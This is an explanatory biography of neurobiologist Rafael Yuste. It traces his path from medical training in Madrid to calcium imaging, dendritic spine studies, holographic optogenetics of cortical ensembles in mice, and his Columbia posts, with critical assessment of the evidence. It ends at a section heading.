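# Rafael Yuste: from medical training in Madrid to neurotechnology at Columbia and neurorights

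## How did a medical student in Madrid come to film the activity of neurons?

Rafael Yuste, born in Madrid in 1963, is a neurobiologist and professor of biological sciences at Columbia University in New York. He helped develop calcium imaging, a way to watch neurons fire by filling them with a dye or protein whose light changes when calcium enters the cell. He later helped start the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme announced in 2013 to develop tools for recording and manipulating brain circuits. He has since campaigned for neurorights, proposed human rights that would protect brain activity and mental life from misuse of neurotechnology (any method or device that records or changes brain activity).

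### Madrid, Cambridge, New York

Most of the detail about Yuste's early years comes from his own account in *Cell*, *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (Yuste, 2017). He wrote it almost thirty years after the main events, so papers from the time are an important check on it.

As a teenager, Yuste read the autobiography of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who argued from 1888 that the nervous system consists of separate cells. He earned his first money counting patients' blood cells under a microscope. From 1982 to 1987 he studied medicine at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid and the Fundación Jiménez Díaz hospital. While a student, he worked on enzymes in one laboratory and fruit-fly genetics in another, then spent two summers as a volunteer with the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner in Cambridge, England.

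Brenner knew that Yuste was interested in neuroscience but put him to work on bacteria. Leslie Barnett, who had earlier worked for Francis Crick, supervised him in the lab. Late one evening she described an experiment that she, Crick and Brenner had done on the genetic code. They had used a chemical to delete single letters from a virus's DNA. The virus stayed defective after one or two deletions, but a third restored it, so cells must read the code three letters at a time. Barnett said the work took an afternoon, with a break for a pint of beer while they waited for the result. Yuste dates his decision to leave medicine for basic research to that conversation. He gave Falling Walls a similar reason in *Rafael Yuste's Mission to Safeguard Neurorights in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2024), citing his contact with Brenner and his group.

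British science was facing cuts, and Brenner advised Yuste to do his doctorate in the United States. After a summer at McGill University in Montreal, Yuste entered Rockefeller University in New York in 1987 and joined the laboratory of Torsten Wiesel. Wiesel had shared a Nobel Prize with David Hubel for recordings from neurons in the visual cortex (the cortex is the brain's outer layer), and now led more than thirty researchers in five or six independent groups. Yuste wanted to work with one of these researchers, Amiram Grinvald, who was imaging the cortex with dyes that respond to voltage. Grinvald steered him instead to Larry Katz, a young postdoctoral researcher with a new way of making brain slices, and suggested that the two try calcium dyes rather than voltage dyes. The chemist Roger Tsien had developed the calcium dyes a few years before, and researchers mostly used them on cells in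 culture.

### What a calcium dye detects

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than its surroundings. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If it rises past a threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium flows in, briefly making the inside positive. Potassium then flows out and the voltage drops back. This action potential, or spike, lasts about a millisecond.

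The same voltage swing opens calcium channels. The concentration of calcium is roughly ten thousand times lower inside a resting neuron than outside, so calcium flows in when the channels open, and even a small amount raises the concentration inside by a large proportion. That makes calcium a much better signal to look for than sodium, whose concentration barely changes with a single spike.

An indicator dye is a molecule whose fluorescence changes when it binds calcium. Fura-2, one of the dyes Yuste tried, absorbs ultraviolet light best at about 380 nanometres when empty and at about 340 when it holds calcium, and it emits light at about 505 nanometres either way. An experimenter can illuminate the cell at 340 and 380 nanometres in turn and divide one brightness by the other. The ratio tracks the calcium level. Barreto-Chang and Dolmetsch point out in *Calcium Imaging of Cortical Neurons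 using Fura-2 AM* (2009) that it does not depend on the amount of dye in the cell or the strength of the lamp.

Getting the dye into the cell is a separate problem, because the dye is electrically charged and charged molecules do not easily cross the cell's fatty membrane. *Calcium Imaging of AM Dyes Following Prolonged Incubation in Acute Neuronal Tissue* describes this limitation. Chemists get around it by capping the charges with acetoxymethyl groups. Once the capped dye enters the cell, enzymes cut off the caps and the dye can no longer leave. In principle, one can therefore soak a whole piece of brain in dye instead of injecting neurons one by one with a glass needle.

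Calcium imaging is good evidence that a cell has been active, but much poorer evidence of exactly when or how often it fired. A spike is over in a millisecond, but the calcium often takes hundreds of milliseconds to clear, so several quick spikes blur into one rise in light. Cameras can add to the blur. *Early hypersynchrony in juvenile PINK1−/− motor cortex is rescued by antidromic stimulation*, a much later experiment with fura-2, used frames of 137 milliseconds, long enough for a busy neuron to fire many times. The same team estimated that about a tenth of the dye-filled cells were astrocytes, which are not neurons but were counted as "silent" ones. In slices of rat visual cortex, the calcium influx grows with the number of spikes, but a weak change of voltage that triggers no spike also lets some calcium in.

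### The flickering lamp

Yuste tried and failed many times to stain populations of neurons with fura-2 and a second dye, rhod-2. On 8 December 1988 he borrowed a slice of developing rat cortex from Alex Peinado, another researcher in the laboratory, soaked it in dye and looked through the microscope. Every neuron in the field of view was fluorescent. Yuste's essay includes a laboratory notebook page with the remark that all the cells had taken up the label, so there is a record from the time of at least the staining.

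Then he made time-lapse films of the slices, and the neurons blinked even though nobody was stimulating them. Katz concluded that the microscope's old arc lamp was flickering and needed changing.

In response, Yuste filmed again that evening with tetrodotoxin (TTX) in the bath. TTX is a pufferfish poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to spike. The flicker should have continued if the lamp was causing it, but it stopped. The next morning Yuste told Katz that "the arc lamp is sensitive to TTX", and Katz replied that Yuste had a thesis.

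The control is neat because it separates the two explanations with one ingredient and one evening's work. It does not show that each blink was a single spike, and the dialogue is recalled from memory. The essay describes these experiments as the start of using calcium indicators to monitor populations of neurons. Other researchers were already using calcium dyes to study single neurons and their branches, but these experiments newly showed a whole area of cortex at once, with each cell distinguishable.

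Yuste and Katz did not publish until 1991, in the journal *Neuron*. Yuste's historical review, *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks* (2015), dates the calcium imaging of neural circuits to that paper, which examined how chemical messengers let calcium into young cortical neurons. Glutamate, the main excitatory messenger, did so largely through the NMDA receptor, a channel that itself passes calcium. GABA, which inhibits neurons in the adult brain, also raised calcium. *GABA and glycine in the developing brain* explains that immature neurons contain a lot of chloride, which is negatively charged. When GABA opens chloride channels, chloride leaves, the inside of the cell becomes less negative, and calcium channels open. Yuste and Katz also saw calcium levels rise and fall together in neighbouring cells.

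Yuste, Peinado and Katz examined the grouping in a second paper, published in *Science* in 1992. In newborn rat cortex, they found patches of neurons that became active together with no outside stimulus, and named them domains. In slices cut parallel to the brain's surface, the domains were 50 to 120 micrometres across. In slices cut at right angles to it, they ran through several layers and looked like the columns of adult cortex, possibly an early form of the adult layout. However, in the part of the cortex that handles touch, the domains were smaller than the "barrels", the patches that each receive signals from one whisker, and did not match them. Gap junctions, tiny pores that join one cell directly to the next, coupled the neurons within each domain.

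In *Neuronal Domains in Developing Neocortex*, Yuste and colleagues (1995) found that the domains stayed active in tetrodotoxin, which blocks spikes, but not in halothane or octanol, which block gap junctions. Activity began at the centre of a domain and spread at about 100 micrometres a second, taking about half a second to reach the edge of a large one. This is extremely slow compared with spikes. They proposed that one or a few trigger neurons become active on their own and activate the rest through gap junctions, either electrically or by passing on a chemical signal.

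Tetrodotoxin abolished the blinking seen in 1988, so it cannot have been the same thing as the domains of 1992, though young cortex can plausibly produce both. Yuste's own work thus showed that a field of neurons can light up together in a calcium film even when sodium spikes are blocked, which is a useful caution about the method.

### Two photons and a dendritic spine

David Tank, a physicist at Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research laboratories in New Jersey, saw a 1989 conference abstract on these patterns. He was already applying calcium dyes to dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. He invited Yuste to give a talk and offered him a job the same day. After finishing his doctorate in 1992, Yuste spent four years at Bell Labs, against the general advice to go to one of the big neuroscience departments in California. Winfried Denk, who had a new kind of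 microscope, worked across the corridor.

Denk had built the two-photon microscope in 1990 at Cornell University with Watt Webb and James Strickler. Calcium dyes at the time needed ultraviolet light, and suitable lenses were hard to make. Tissue also scatters light, so confocal microscopes had to use so much light that "You basically burned your tissue," as Denk told Takemura in *Two-Photon Microscopy's Historic Influence on Neuroscience*. Denk got the idea for a solution from a library book on laser microscopy, according to SPIE's *Plumbing the Depths of Multiphoton Microscopy*. With a borrowed laser, the set-up took about six hours, and collecting the data for the paper took two or three days.

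In ordinary fluorescence, a molecule absorbs one photon, jumps to a higher energy, and gives some of that energy back as visible light. In two-photon excitation, it absorbs two photons at almost the same instant, each with half the energy and therefore twice the wavelength. A dye that needs ultraviolet light at 390 nanometres will respond to pairs of infrared photons at 780. Such coincidences are very rare. To produce enough of them, the laser packs its light into pulses lasting millionths of a billionth of a second, and a lens concentrates the photons further by focusing the beam to a point.

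In two-photon microscopy, practically all the fluorescence comes from the focal point. When a beam of power *P* passes through a thin layer of tissue where its cross-section has area *A*, its intensity there is *P*/*A*. One-photon fluorescence is proportional to intensity, so the layer's total light is proportional to (*P*/*A*) × *A* = *P*. This is the same at every depth, so light from above and below the focus clouds the image. Two-photon fluorescence is proportional to the square of intensity, because two photons have to coincide, so the layer's total light is proportional to (*P*/*A*)² × *A* = *P*²/*A*. Where the beam is ten times wider than at the focus, its area is a hundred times larger and the layer gives off a hundredth as much light.

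The microscope therefore needs no camera. It sweeps the laser's focus across the tissue, a detector collects the emitted light, and a computer assigns that light to the place where the laser was pointing at that moment, so it doesn't much matter if the light scatters on its way out. Infrared light also penetrates further. Bundschuh, in *Introduction to Multiphoton Microscopy*, puts the reach of a conventional microscope at about 100 micrometres, whereas two-photon microscopes can now image deeper than a millimetre. But longer wavelengths do not focus as tightly, so the focal spot is somewhat larger, and it was not obvious beforehand that it would be small enough for what Yuste wanted to look at.

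That was the dendritic spine, a knob about a thousandth of a millimetre across that sticks out from a dendrite, usually on a thin neck. *Structure and function of dendritic spines* (Nimchinsky, Sabatini and Svoboda, 2002) explains that each spine typically receives a single excitatory synapse. A neuron may have thousands of spines. Why does it have them, when a synapse could sit directly on the dendrite? One idea was that the neck traps calcium, so that each synapse has its own chemistry. Some imaging experiments supported this, but more recent ones had cast doubt on it.

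In *Dendritic spines as basic functional units of neuronal integration*, Yuste and Denk (1995) measured calcium in individual spines of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, using slices of this memory-related region from rats. When they stimulated the incoming fibres too weakly to make the cell fire, calcium rose in isolated spines. Sometimes it failed to rise, apparently at random, as one would expect from a single unreliable synapse, and drugs that block the receiving side of the synapse abolished the rise. When the cell body fired a single spike, calcium rose quickly in spines all over the cell. When they paired the stimulation with a spike, the calcium response was often larger than the sum of the separate responses.

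The last result is the most important because a spine that responds extra strongly when its synapse is active and the cell fires is detecting that the two events coincide. In the 1940s, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that such coincidences strengthen connections between neurons. The experiment showed that each spine has its own signal that could serve this purpose, but it did not show any strengthening.

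The 1995 claim is about calcium, so it is narrower than the word "unit" in the paper's title might suggest. Whether spines are also electrically separate took longer to work out. In 2002 Nimchinsky and colleagues described them as primarily biochemical rather than electrical compartments. Columbia University's *Rafael Yuste* page cites newer data as evidence that they can be electrical compartments too, and the Yuste Lab's *Publications* list includes a 2021 paper on that question in living animals.

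### Lunch at Bell Labs

Yuste has written that perhaps the most influential part of those years was the daily lunch, where Tank's group argued about how brains work. He defended the neuron doctrine, the view he had brought from Wiesel's laboratory, which holds that the single neuron is the unit of structure and function in the nervous system. On this view, you learn what a neuron does by finding its receptive field, the particular feature of the world that makes it fire, such as an edge at a certain angle.

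Tank and John Hopfield took the other side. Hopfield was a physicist on the Bell Labs staff from 1973 to 1996, according to the biography that accompanies Hopfield (2014), *Using the Emergent Dynamics of Attractor Networks for Computation*. He was also a professor at Caltech for most of that time, so he probably wasn't at every lunch. In 1982 he had published a model in which memories are stored across the network rather than in any particular neuron.

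Suppose ten neurons have often fired together, strengthening the connections among them each time. If only four of them then fire, they excite the other six past threshold, and soon all ten are keeping one another active. Recovering a whole pattern from part of it is called pattern completion. The full pattern is an attractor, a state of activity that the network settles into from many different starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes.

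Hopfield's contribution was to show mathematically why such a network must settle. Write *s*ᵢ = 1 if neuron *i* is firing and −1 if it is silent, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*. Define the "energy" of a pattern as

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

with the sum running over all pairs in both orders. The energy is low when strongly connected neurons agree. Let the neurons update one at a time, each adding up its inputs, *h*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ, and firing if the total is positive. If connections are equally strong in both directions and no neuron connects to itself, every change of state lowers *E* by 2|*h*ᵢ|. There are only finitely many patterns, so the network cannot go downhill for ever. It stops in a valley, and learning is a matter of digging valleys where the memories should be.

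The proof depends heavily on the assumption that connections are equally strong in both directions, which need not be true of real synapses. Still, the model gave Yuste an account of what the spontaneous activity might be for, which the neuron doctrine had not. Receptive fields cannot easily explain activity that occurs without a stimulus, but a network with feedback can generate it on its own. He left Bell Labs, in his own phrase, "a born-again neural network biophysicist".

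In the 2015 review, Yuste argued that researchers who record one neuron at a time will produce theories about single neurons, just as someone who examines a television screen pixel by pixel will never follow the film. He also argued that because a pyramidal cell in the cortex probably connects with tens of thousands of others, any one of them should be dispensable. There is evidence against this view, some of which he cited himself. Stimulating a single neuron can change a rodent's behaviour, which is hard to explain if individual neurons hardly matter.

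The neuroscientist Mikail Rubinov objected that the review blurred the distinction between artificial networks that solve problems on a computer and models that describe a real brain, and that the classic artificial networks had largely failed to connect with observation. Yuste mostly agreed, replying that causal experiments had not yet rigorously demonstrated any network model. His reply was much more cautious than his 2017 essay, in which he was "convinced" that such models were about to replace the neuron doctrine, although he ended that essay too by conceding that the ideas may be plain wrong.

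Others have since become more confident. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argued that researchers can now rigorously claim that the brain builds attractor networks and computes with them, and named systems in which they have been identified. Their strongest cases are continuous attractors, where the stable states form an unbroken range, like the floor of a long trough rather than a set of separate valleys. This supports the general idea Yuste took from the lunches, but it does not establish that small groups of neurons in the visual cortex work as attractors, the version he pursued at Columbia from 1996. Filming could show that the same neurons kept firing together, but testing whether they worked as a group would require switching on a few of them and seeing whether the rest followed.

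## How does the Columbia laboratory read and write activity in the visual cortex?

Yuste's group at Columbia first used recordings to look for neuronal ensembles, which are groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together and may act as one functional unit. Firing together doesn't prove that neurons act as a unit, because some will fire together by chance in any long recording. One of the group's early claims drew this objection.

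### Cortical songs

In 2004 Yuji Ikegaya, Yuste and colleagues reported in *Science* that patterns of spontaneous activity in the cortex repeat. They recorded the signals arriving at single neurons, in brain slices and living animals, and found patterns that recurred minutes later with millisecond accuracy. Calcium imaging of the slices showed cells becoming active again in the same order. The team called such sequences "cortical songs".

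A recording cut into 1,000 windows offers 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare, so if each pair had a one in 100,000 chance of matching, about five would match by chance. Ikegaya's team estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data and searching the shuffled versions, which contained fewer repeats than the real data. But if shuffling also destroys ordinary features of the signal, such as slow swings in voltage, the shuffled data will be too random and contain too few repeats for a fair comparison.

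Mokeichev, Lampl and colleagues made this argument in *Neuron* in 2007. They found many repeats in recordings from anaesthetised rats and cats, but the repeats no longer stood out when they compared the recordings with random signals that kept more of the natural dynamics. They concluded that chance could produce the songs. Ilan Lampl, the senior author, had also co-written the 2004 paper.

Ikegaya, Yuste and colleagues replied in *PLoS ONE* in 2008. They ran the critics' tests on their original data and still found more repeats than expected by chance. They also accepted many of the critics' conclusions about the critics' own recordings, and suggested that recording conditions might explain the difference. Their reply supports the 2004 data more than it supports a general claim about the cortex. The laboratory's later experiments use a looser definition, grouping neurons that are active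 within the same fifth of a second, so those results don't depend on sequences that repeat with millisecond precision. The group then moved from recording neurons to activating them.

### One laser to read, another to write

Optogenetics genetically modifies chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Karl Deisseroth of Stanford University and other scientists developed it in the early 2000s, according to The New York Times (2019). For its experiments on behaviour, the Columbia group injected two viruses into the visual cortex of mice. One carried the gene for GCaMP, a protein that does the same job as a calcium dye but is made by the neuron itself. The other carried the gene for C1V1, an opsin. This membrane channel opens when it absorbs light, which lets charge flow in and makes the neuron fire.

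Ordinary optogenetics illuminates a whole region and activates every cell there that has the opsin. *Simultaneous two-photon imaging and two-photon optogenetics of cortical circuits in three dimensions* (Yang, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes a more selective microscope with two lasers. The first, at 940 nanometres, images the GCaMP, and the second, at 1,040 nanometres, opens the C1V1 channels. Both rely on two-photon excitation, so each acts almost entirely at its focus. The difference in wavelength limits how much the imaging laser activates the opsin.

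A spatial light modulator splits the second beam into many spots and aims each at a chosen neuron, a method called holographic stimulation. The modulator is a liquid-crystal panel whose pixels each delay the light by an adjustable fraction of a wavelength. If the delay grows steadily across the panel, the beam leaves at an angle and the lens focuses it slightly to one side. Combining several such delay patterns sends light to several points at once, and adding a curved delay moves a point up or down. *Technical Development of Two-Photon Optogenetic Stimulation and Its Potential Application* (Hira and Isomura, 2025) explains that a computer has to find a workable pattern by trial and correction because the panel controls only the light's delay, not its brightness. Mirrors then move each spot in a small spiral to cover the cell body.

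Splitting the beam is expensive. With *N* spots, each gets 1/*N* of the power, and because two-photon absorption depends on the square of intensity, each gets only 1/*N*² of the excitation. Ten spots leave a hundredth each. The remedy is to deliver the light in fewer, stronger pulses. If a laser of average power *P* fires *f* pulses a second, each pulse carries energy *P*/*f*, so for pulses of a fixed length the total excitation is proportional to

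*f* × (*P*/*f*)² = *P*²/*f*

Imaging lasers typically fire 80 million pulses a second. Cutting the rate to one million gives 80 times the excitation for the same average power. The lower rate suits opsins because an open channel takes around ten milliseconds to close, so most pulses from an imaging laser would hit channels that are already open.

Yang and colleagues targeted 83 neurons at once, in a block of cortex 480 micrometres square and 150 micrometres deep, using 300 milliwatts for about a tenth of a second. The figure "more than 80 neurons" refers to those targeted, of which more than 50 responded. When the team split the targets into groups of 40 and 43, more than 30 in each group responded. Some cells that had fired when stimulated alone or in a small group did not fire when more neurons were stimulated together. The team suspected that the stimulated neurons were exciting nearby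 inhibitory neurons, which then suppressed these cells.

Stimulation also sometimes activated untargeted neurons within about 20 micrometres of a target, or roughly the width of two cell bodies. Either stray light on their branches or signals from the targeted cells could explain this. That ambiguity matters for any experiment in which stimulating a few neurons appears to activate others.

### Building an ensemble

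In 2016 the group reported in *Science* that it had created an ensemble artificially. In *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues worked with six awake mice on a treadmill. They first stimulated neurons one at a time, which had little effect on the rest of the network. Next they repeatedly activated a whole population together. According to Hira and Isomura, the laser swept across the entire field of view during this step, so the team did not choose the neurons individually. The team then stimulated single neurons again.

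After the training, stimulating one neuron could activate a consistent group of others, and did so about 64.5% of the time. This is called pattern completion, and Hopfield's model predicts it for a network that has stored a pattern. The group also became active without stimulation. The next day, its members still fired together more than before the training, and stimulating single neurons could still activate the group.

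The before-and-after comparison is the strength of the experiment, because stray light from stimulating a single cell should have been much the same both times. But the 64.5% applies only to selected neurons, about 8% of the ensemble, so most members were not shown to have this power. The neurophysicist David Kleinfeld told The Scientist that the researchers had, in a sense, created "a memory for a visual feature that does not exist", but the mice had no task, and the experiment did not test whether they noticed.

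The 2016 paper presented the result as support for Hebb's idea of strengthened connections. *Intrinsic excitability mechanisms of neuronal ensemble formation* (Alejandre-García, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory, complicates this interpretation. The team repeated the procedure in brain slices, where they could measure individual connections with electrodes. The average correlation within stimulated pairs of neurons rose from 0.02 to 0.2, although 11 of the 13 pairs had no direct connection. Existing connections tended to weaken at first and grew moderately stronger after 20 minutes' rest. The larger and more persistent change was in the neurons themselves. Their spike threshold fell and their membrane resistance rose, so the same incoming current produced a bigger change in voltage.

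Alejandre-García and colleagues compare this to an iceberg. Connections too weak to make a neuron fire are below the water, and raising the neuron's excitability lifts them above it. In Hopfield's model, learning changes the connection strengths *w*ᵢⱼ, whereas in these experiments it mostly makes the cells easier to trigger. That could produce pattern completion, but it seems a less specific way to store a memory, since an excitable neuron responds more readily to all its inputs. The evidence comes from brain slices and small samples, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for synapses in a living animal.

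### Two neurons and a lick

The next step was to give the mice something to do. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained thirsty mice to lick a spout when stripes drifted across a screen in one direction (the "Go" pattern) and to hold back when they drifted at right angles to it ("No-Go"). A correct lick earned a drop of water. The score was

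performance = hits / (hits + misses) − false choices / (false choices + correct rejections)

or the hit rate minus the false-choice rate. The subtraction stops a mouse from scoring well by licking at everything, since a 100% hit rate minus a 100% false-choice rate is zero. On the first day of the task the mice scored 83% − 52% = 31%. Experts scored above 75%.

To find the ensembles, the team turned each frame of the calcium film, about 200 milliseconds long, into a list of ones and zeros for active and silent neurons. They kept the frames in which more neurons were active than chance would predict, and compared every pair of frames by the cosine of the angle between the lists:

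cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Two frames with four active neurons each, three of them shared, have a similarity of 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75. Similar frames form clusters, and each cluster defines an ensemble. In trained mice, the Go ensemble had about 14 of the 50 to 120 neurons in view and appeared in 88% of Go presentations. The No-Go ensembles appeared in only 38% of No-Go presentations.

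The team then had to guess which members could trigger the rest. They fitted a conditional random field, a statistical model in which points represent neurons and links represent how strongly one neuron's activity depends on another's. Good candidates had strong links to other members, and their activity was a good predictor of when the Go pattern was on the screen. The links are correlations rather than observed synapses, so only stimulation could show whether these "pattern-completion neurons" would trigger the others.

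In the first test, the team showed the Go pattern while stimulating 6 to 13 neurons outside the Go ensemble. In the second, they lowered the contrast until the mice struggled, then stimulated at least two pattern-completion neurons while showing the faint image.

| Condition | Go ensemble appeared | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal contrast | 88% | 81.5% |
| Normal contrast, outside neurons stimulated | 4.3% | 66.8% |
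| Low contrast | 46.7% | 58.3% |
| Low contrast, pattern-completion neurons stimulated | 91.5% | 82.6% |

The low-contrast score, which is the hit rate minus the false-choice rate, is 76% − 17.7% = 58.3%. With stimulation, the hit rate rose to 89.5% and the false-choice rate fell to 7.5%, which gives 82.0%, slightly below the 82.6% in the paper. Stimulating other members of the Go ensemble did not make the ensemble appear more reliably, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. Over 40% of the improvement came from fewer false choices, which is odd because reactivating the Go ensemble explains why mice would lick more at the Go pattern, but not why they would lick less at the other one.

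Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that ensembles can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but "necessary" looks too strong. Disruption almost abolished the Go ensemble, yet performance fell by only about 15 points. If the mice had needed those particular neurons, they should have done far worse. The microscope imaged a patch of cortex about a quarter of a millimetre across, so neurons outside it could have carried the same information. The result shows that the disruption harmed performance, a weaker claim but still a causal one.

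The test of sufficiency used a grey screen with no image. Stimulating two pattern-completion neurons recalled the whole Go ensemble in only about 5% of trials. Performance was 70.8% in those trials and 18.3% when recall was partial. If the remaining 95% of trials all counted as partial recall, and performance measures how often the mouse licked, then the mouse licked after roughly 21% of stimulations, and more than four-fifths of those licks occurred without full recall.

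Another problem with the comparison is that the team chose when to stimulate but not when recall would succeed. A mouse that happened to be alert or expecting water might have been readier both to complete the pattern and to lick, so the ensemble may not have caused the lick. The low-contrast experiment is better evidence because the team controlled which trials got the stimulation. Even so, all these tests used six mice, and the experimenters knew which condition each was in. Stimulating one neuron was never enough, according to unpublished data mentioned in the paper, whereas it could be enough in the artificial ensembles of 2016.

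### The Stanford mice

Three weeks after the Columbia paper appeared online, Deisseroth's group published a very similar experiment in *Science*, *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. Marshel, Kim and colleagues also taught mice to tell two orientations of stripes apart, and used a new, more light-sensitive opsin, ChRmine, to control neurons across a larger volume. Stimulating neurons tuned to the correct orientation improved the mice's choices when the stripes were faint, and in darkness it could make them lick as if the stripes were there. The activity spread to many related neurons that the laser had not stimulated. The team could also reach layer 5, deeper than the layer 2/3 neurons that the Columbia group studied, and found that stimulating smaller groups there was as effective as stimulating larger groups in layer 2/3.

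Two laboratories with different opsins and equipment got the same broad result, so a technical fluke is unlikely. It is still unclear how few neurons are needed. The New York Times reported a minimum of two for the Stanford experiment, while Live Science's *It's a Mystery Why We Are Not Constantly Hallucinating* put it at about 20. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) systematically varied the number in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch and found a lower bound of about 14. This need not contradict Columbia's figure of two, because the Columbia team had picked its neurons for their influence, and those two rarely recalled the whole ensemble when no image was on the screen.

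News reports described the Stanford mice as hallucinating. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who had no part in the study, cautioned in The New York Times that such experiments reveal little about a mouse's inner experience: "It's not like a creature can tell you". She wondered whether stimulated mice saw the stripes more clearly or were just less distracted by misleading signals. Her caution applies equally to the Columbia mice. Training had tied the Go pattern to water, so a mouse might have licked because it saw stripes or only because it felt an urge to lick. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues suggest that ensembles are internal representations of a stimulus, or "perceptual states", but their data cannot distinguish between these two explanations for the licking.

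### Neurons that fall silent

In the experiments of 2016 and 2019, an ensemble meant a set of active neurons. Pérez-Ortega, Akrouh and Yuste (2024), in *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons*, argue that an ensemble also includes neurons that go quiet. They filmed an average of 538 active neurons in each of 12 mice and grouped the frames by similarity, using an algorithm that had no information about what was on the screen. On average, an ensemble had 108 neurons that switched on (the "onsemble") and 139 that went quiet (the "offsemble").

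The silent neurons seem to have been actively suppressed, rather than simply having nothing to respond to. Their calcium signal decayed faster during the stimulus that silenced them, with a time constant of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual nearly six. The on and off groups together predicted the orientation of the stripes better than either did alone. This suggests another explanation for the 2019 disruption experiment, in which the laser may have done harm partly by forcing neurons to fire when their silence was informative. Pérez-Ortega and colleagues did not switch any neurons on or off, so it is still unknown whether the mouse's brain uses the silence.

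The laboratory has also looked for ensembles in *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp with a net of neurons and no brain. The animal stretches and contracts so much that individual cells are hard to follow. *Tracking calcium dynamics from individual neurons in behaving animals* (Lagache, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes software for tracking them and reports three main ensembles with no neurons in common, whose activity was correlated with contraction and elongation. In the mouse cortex, one neuron can belong to several ensembles and be on in one and off in another. The link between a group of neurons and a movement is much easier to see in *Hydra*, though here too the evidence is correlational.

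Work from other laboratories complicates the findings in mice. In their review, Hira and Isomura report that exciting cortical neurons usually suppresses the surrounding circuit overall, although related neurons can still become active. They cite a 2024 experiment by Bounds and Adesnik in which stimulating the neurons most responsive to an image gave no special advantage in detecting it. Detection depended on how much other activity the stimulation set off. They also cite a 2025 study of the motor cortex in which stimulating about 20 well-chosen neurons could start a movement but stimulating about 10 could not. They conclude that the effects on behaviour need careful re-examination under different conditions.

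Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used holographic stimulation to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of resting mice, and found that one neuron could briefly recruit a large fraction of the surrounding network. If single neurons can do that without any training, the spread of activity does not by itself show that a stored pattern is being completed. In the 2016 experiment, however, the same kind of stimulation did little before training and recruited a consistent group of neurons afterwards, which partly resolves this problem.

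## What posts, public projects and honours followed?

Yuste joined Columbia's Department of Biological Sciences in 1996 as an assistant professor. He gained tenure in 2002 and became a full professor in 2006. He also took on three other posts, and Columbia's web pages conflict on some of the details.

### Kavli, Howard Hughes and the Neurotechnology Center

In March 2004 the Kavli Foundation, a California charity that supports basic science, gave Columbia $7.5 million for a new institute to find experimental and computational ways of working out how signals in neural circuits control behaviour. Columbia University Medical Center's *Brain Science Institute At Columbia Established By Kavli Foundation Gift* (2004) names the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel as director, with Thomas Jessell and Yuste as co-directors. This announcement also confirms the 2004 start and the name Kavli Institute for Brain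 Science, which a biography on a Columbia data science page wrongly gives as 2005 and "Kavli Institute for Brain Circuits". Yuste's term ended in 2021, when Daphna Shohamy and Larry Abbott took over, according to the Kavli Institute for Brain Science's *Our Directors* page. An outdated medical school profile, Columbia University's *Rafael Yuste, MD, PhD*, still lists him as co-director.

Yuste's second post, as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), brought much more money. HHMI, a large private funder of biomedical research, chose him in 2005 as one of a group of 43. It pays its investigators' salaries and research costs while they stay at their universities. Yuste said in Columbia University Medical Center's *Two Columbia Neuroscientists Named Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigators* (2005) that the money would allow long projects and risky ones, such as new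 techniques that ordinary grants were unlikely to cover.

HHMI ended the arrangement after about eight years. According to Yuste in *Releasing the Hydra with Rafael Yuste*, a 2025 profile in The Transmitter, he told the panel at his 2013 review that he wanted to test whether the cortex works as a neural network. A panel member stood up to disagree, and about a week later Yuste received a letter saying that HHMI would not renew him. HHMI told the magazine that it does not comment on personnel matters, so Yuste's is the only account of the reasons. His dates are consistent with HHMI's *2011 Annual Report* (2011), which still lists him as an investigator, and with Columbia now calling him an HHMI alumnus. The funding may have continued for a while after the 2013 decision.

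Yuste's accounts of his funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, do not quite agree. He told The Transmitter that he had returned his NIH grants because it seemed unfair to draw on both NIH and HHMI, and that he "luckily regained NIH funding" after HHMI dropped him. But in the 2017 essay, which does not mention HHMI, he wrote that the National Eye Institute, part of NIH, had supported him continuously at Columbia for over two decades.

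Yuste wrote ten grant applications in 2013. That September he won the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, worth $2.5 million, to test the hypothesis that the cortex is a random circuit. Roughly, this means that neurons connect to their neighbours with little selectivity, so any order in their activity must come from how the network behaves and learns rather than from a detailed wiring plan. HHMI declined to fund closely related ideas the same year.

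The same month, Sydney Brenner visited Columbia and told Yuste over lunch that he would never convince the sceptics. Brenner suggested going back to basics with *Hydra*, which has between 200 and 2,000 neurons, and this led to the laboratory's work on that animal.

Yuste's third post is director of the Neurotechnology Center, which Columbia founded on 17 October 2014, according to Columbia University's *Columbia Establishes NeuroTechnology Center, Latest Step in Commitment to Interdisciplinary Neuroscience* (2014). The center brings together people who build tools for studying the brain and people who use them. Its first co-directors were an electrical engineer, a chemist who designs molecular probes and a statistician who analyses neural recordings. The Kavli Foundation, which had already helped Yuste with a far larger project, paid for the center's early activities.

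### From Chicheley Hall to the White House

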